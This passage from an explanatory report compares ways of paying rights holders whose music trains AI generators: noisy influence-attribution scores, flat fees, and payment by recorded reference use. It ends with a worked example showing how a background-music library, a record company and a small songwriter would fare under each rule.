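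Current methods are far noisier. The researchers retrained their audio model without each of the 22 catalogues in turn and compared the results with the scores. For the median artist, the true contribution varied about 0.05 times as much as the noise, which gives a royalty rate of roughly 2.4%. At most one artist had scores accurate enough for royalties to beat a flat fee, and in a separate test on 100 artists' melodies and harmonies, none did. Closing half the gap to perfect attribution would take scores with 25 to 40 times less noise relative to the signal. The researchers appear to have retrained only once per catalogue, so part of the measured error may be random variation between training runs, but the shortfall is large enough that a better comparison would probably not reverse the conclusion for most artists.

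Flat fees move the dispute from measurement to negotiation, where a large record company can refuse a poor offer but a single songwriter usually can't. If the developer offers everyone the same fee, artists with better alternatives leave first. *What's a Credit Worth?* argues that these are often the artists with the most distinctive styles, whom the remaining catalogues can't replace. A flat fee also leaves the developer with all the extra revenue if its service does better than expected.

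### Payment by recorded use

Payment by recorded use tracks which songs went into making an output, which is easier to establish than their influence on the model. Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-by-Design*, propose a music generator that keeps its training data separate from a catalogue of reference songs. It would work in four steps:

1. The user picks one or more reference songs from the catalogue. A user who only types a description sees a list of matching songs and chooses from it.
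2. The system checks that the owners allow this use. The default is no, and an owner can allow private use but refuse commercial release.
3. The model generates music in the style of the chosen songs.
4. The system records the choice and pays the owners.

Rights holders could inspect the records to confirm their payments. *From Generation to Attribution* describes a similar system that stores music as small components and triggers a record and a payment each time one is used.

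The developer still keeps the records and could leave some uses out, but a collecting society can test this cheaply by posing as a customer. It would generate songs from known references and check whether the records include those uses. If the developer omitted 5% of uses at random, the society would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one omission with 100 test songs. The society would need no more access to the model than a customer has, but the test would work only if the developer couldn't recognise the test accounts.

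A record proves that the system received a song, but not that the song affected the result. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inputs affected the output of MixAudio, a generator from the South Korean company Neutune, where most of the researchers work. MixAudio can create several instrument parts at once, each from its own reference recording, and can also use an existing track as accompaniment. When the researchers swapped the reference recording, the new part's similarity in tone to the old recording fell from 0.92 to 0.64, about the level of two unrelated clips, while its similarity to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89. When they swapped the accompaniment, the harmony followed the new track and the tone barely changed.

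A rival generator, ACE-Step, produced music that reflected the reference recording's tone but little of the accompaniment's harmony. A rule that paid for every recorded input could therefore pay the owner of an accompanying track for music that had almost no effect on the output. Contributors would need a test like this for each new version of a model.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether MixAudio copied music missing from its records. Their detection software flagged 59 of 994 generated parts, and listeners found one significant unrecorded copy among them. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own system, and the generated parts did not include vocals.

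Paying by recorded use loses accuracy mainly because it ignores what the model learned in training. A song could influence the model a great deal and earn nothing because no user selects it. Morreale and colleagues suggest a flat payment for training, or a division based on influence estimates, which they think might be fairer despite the uncertainty. With a list of suggested songs, the developer could also save money by ranking its own royalty-free music first.

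To see who would gain under each rule, suppose three owners share a reserved pool of $1 million for 10,000 songs. A background-music library owns 7,000 of the songs, a record company owns 2,900 well-known ones, and a songwriter with an unusual style owns 100. Suppose also that a perfect measure would assign 40% of the influence to the library, 50% to the record company and 10% to the songwriter, and that users choose their songs as references 5%, 92% and 3% of the time, respectively.

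| | Perfect influence measure | Equal pay per song | Recorded use | Half equal pay, half recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background-music library | $400,000 | $700,000 | $50,000 | $375,000 |
| Record company | $500,000 | $290,000 | $920,000 | $605,000 |
| Songwriter | $100,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

Equal pay favours the largest catalogue, while pay based on recorded use favours the most famous one. Combining them brings the library and the record company closer to what they would earn from a perfect measure, but the songwriter still gets only a fifth of what the songs are worth to the model. A contributor with few songs, little fame and a large influence has the most to lose from giving up attribution, but is least able to pay for an audit of it.
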